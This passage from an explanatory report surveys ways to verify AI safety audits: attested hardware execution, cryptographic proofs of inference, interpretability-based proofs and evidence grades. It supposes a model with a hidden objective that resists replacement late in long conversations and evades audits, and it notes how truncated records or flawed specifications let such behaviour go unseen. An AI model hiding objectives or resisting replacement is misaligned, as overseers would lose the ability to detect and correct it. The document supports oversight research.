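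In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a version of this for safety tests. The developer sends an encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's secrets. The protected region runs the tests and publishes the result alongside digests of the model, the test code and the data. Users can later get evidence that the model answering them has the same digest, which would show the official that Alder had examined the version now in use.

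The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about 110 times slower than an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics processors with protected regions could reduce the overhead to about five times. Limited memory also forced them to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, so an attested finding about it is weaker evidence about the original.

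A developer can also prove a claim about a model cryptographically, without a special processor. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digest that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and expresses each step of the arithmetic as equations that hold only if the step is correct. The checker doesn't have to go through all the equations. For example, two different polynomials of degree 10 can be equal at no more than 10 points. If a dishonest developer claims they are the same, a checker who compares them at a point chosen at random from a billion has at most a 10 in a billion chance of missing the difference. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker also learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

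Such a proof shows which question an answer came from, so it would expose the cheating developer in Goyal and colleagues' simulation, who reported the model's answer to a different question.

### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes much longer than running the model, but researchers have recently produced proofs for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system, Sable, handles 32 billion. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve's times come from *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times in the table are only roughly comparable.

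| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | One new token after a prompt of 1,024 | 59 seconds | 21 seconds |

Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, an audit firm could easily afford proofs for 1,000 transcripts of that length, which would cost about $64 and take one graphics processor about 26 hours.

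Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that gives exactly the same result every time. Sable's version of its main test model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. A proof about the altered model is therefore direct evidence about the public service only if that service runs the altered model.

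*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from models as companies normally run them, but reports that proving took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

These figures are for producing text. An autoencoder performs more arithmetic of the same kind, so a proof could probably cover Birch's latent too. The software that makes and checks the proofs could still contain mistakes. Solberg reports that Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

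### Proofs about every input

All four methods concern particular runs, but a hidden objective might appear only on inputs that nobody has tried. A proof about every possible input would be much stronger, and interpretability might make such a proof feasible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on tiny networks that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

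The obvious proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and count the right answers. This gives an exact result, but the work grows so quickly with the length of the input that nobody could do it for a language model. Gross and colleagues instead studied how the networks find the largest number in the input. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to most. They used this to show that a network that answers certain simple inputs correctly must also answer many others correctly. The table gives averages for 151 networks.

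| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's main components | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a fuller explanation of how it works | 2 million | 70.2% |

A program calculates the guaranteed accuracy from the network's parameters, and a separate mathematical argument shows that the real accuracy can't be lower. The official therefore wouldn't have to trust the analyst's explanation. If the explanation is poor, the guarantee will be weak, but it will still be true. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to assess explanations.

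The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained errors in one component might cancel those in the next, but unless someone can show that they do, the proof must assume they add up. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee could fall almost to zero for networks that were nearly always right. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger models.

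Later work has made some progress. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in image-recognition models, with guarantees that cover a continuous range of inputs. Gross and his colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder and describes several layers at once. The paper's main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single layer but not for the whole model, and according to the paper it isn't yet practical for large models.

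Even a practical method would need a precise definition of the property to be proved. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for whether a model has a hidden objective. A guarantee about average behaviour could also miss the cases that matter. A model proved to behave well on 99.9 per cent of inputs may still misbehave on the rest, and those could be the inputs that give it a chance to do lasting harm.

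### Integrity and coverage

The evidence grades in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme depend on who could still falsify a record without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The system itself, or anyone who runs it |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator, host or provider |
| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | The provider, by inventing entries before signing them |
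| 3 | Records from attested execution or with a proof of the run | Someone who compromises the attestation, such as the hardware maker |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If Alder attests its activations but keeps the list of transcripts it tested in an ordinary file on the developer's computers, its evidence gets a 1.

These grades measure a record's integrity (whether anyone could have altered it), not its coverage (how much of the subject it describes). Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a company that records the contents of public web addresses. Of the 3,413 addresses it had observed, it had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of their contents. In 74 of these cases, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most that the company's software would accept. The digest of such a file is correct, and the company could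 sign it, have it witnessed and attest it, but it is still evidence only about the part that the software read.

Alder could make the same mistake by cutting off every transcript after 2,000 words. If the model starts to resist being replaced only late in long conversations, the attested records will be genuine but won't include any of the resistance.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to declare whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They report this separately from the grade because a record's completeness does not determine whether it is genuine. Without a declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The official can use these declarations without technical training. For example, a declared limit of 2,000 words should worry her if she is about to permit conversations that last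 for hours.

### From a valid record to a conclusion

Let *P* be Alder's analysis program, *M* the model, *X* the texts and *R* the result. Attested execution or a cryptographic proof can establish that

*P*(*M*, *X*) = *R*

The official wants to know whether *M* has a hidden objective. To answer that from the equation, she also needs the premise that *P* would probably have given a different result if *M* had one. The equation doesn't support this premise. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that good evidence from a badly designed audit is only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, if Alder's autoencoder has no latent for the objective, the program will run correctly and find nothing, and the proof that it found nothing will be valid.

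Known-answer tests can support the missing premise. Attestation makes them more useful by showing that Alder ran the same program on the planted faults as on the real model, but it can't show that the planted faults resemble natural ones.

The official can estimate how much a proof would help her. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Alder would write a clean report whatever it found. If Alder is otherwise like the competent auditor in the earlier example, a model with a clean report has a 10.7 per cent chance of being faulty. Proof that Alder ran its analysis and reported the true result would lower this to 7.7 per cent, but no further, because the method misses 30 per cent of faults even when Alder uses it honestly.

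With attested execution, a reader also has to trust the hardware maker, which could sign false reports or sell a processor with a flaw that lets others forge them. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the maker was Amazon. They suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which maker to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model. With a cryptographic proof, the reader doesn't have to trust a hardware maker, but still has to trust the people who wrote the proof software.

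Whoever writes the specification decides which program, texts and version of the model the proof will cover, and later checks won't reveal a bad choice. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. Attesting the package would have confirmed its name and version without revealing that the rules were off. The official can reduce this risk by publishing the specification and paying Birch to look for faults in it before Alder begins.

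Finally, she depends on whoever interprets the result. Even if both firms accept that the memo activated the latent, they can disagree about whether the latent represents one of the model's goals or only a subject it can discuss. A proof checker can't settle this, because nobody has defined the difference in terms a checker could use.
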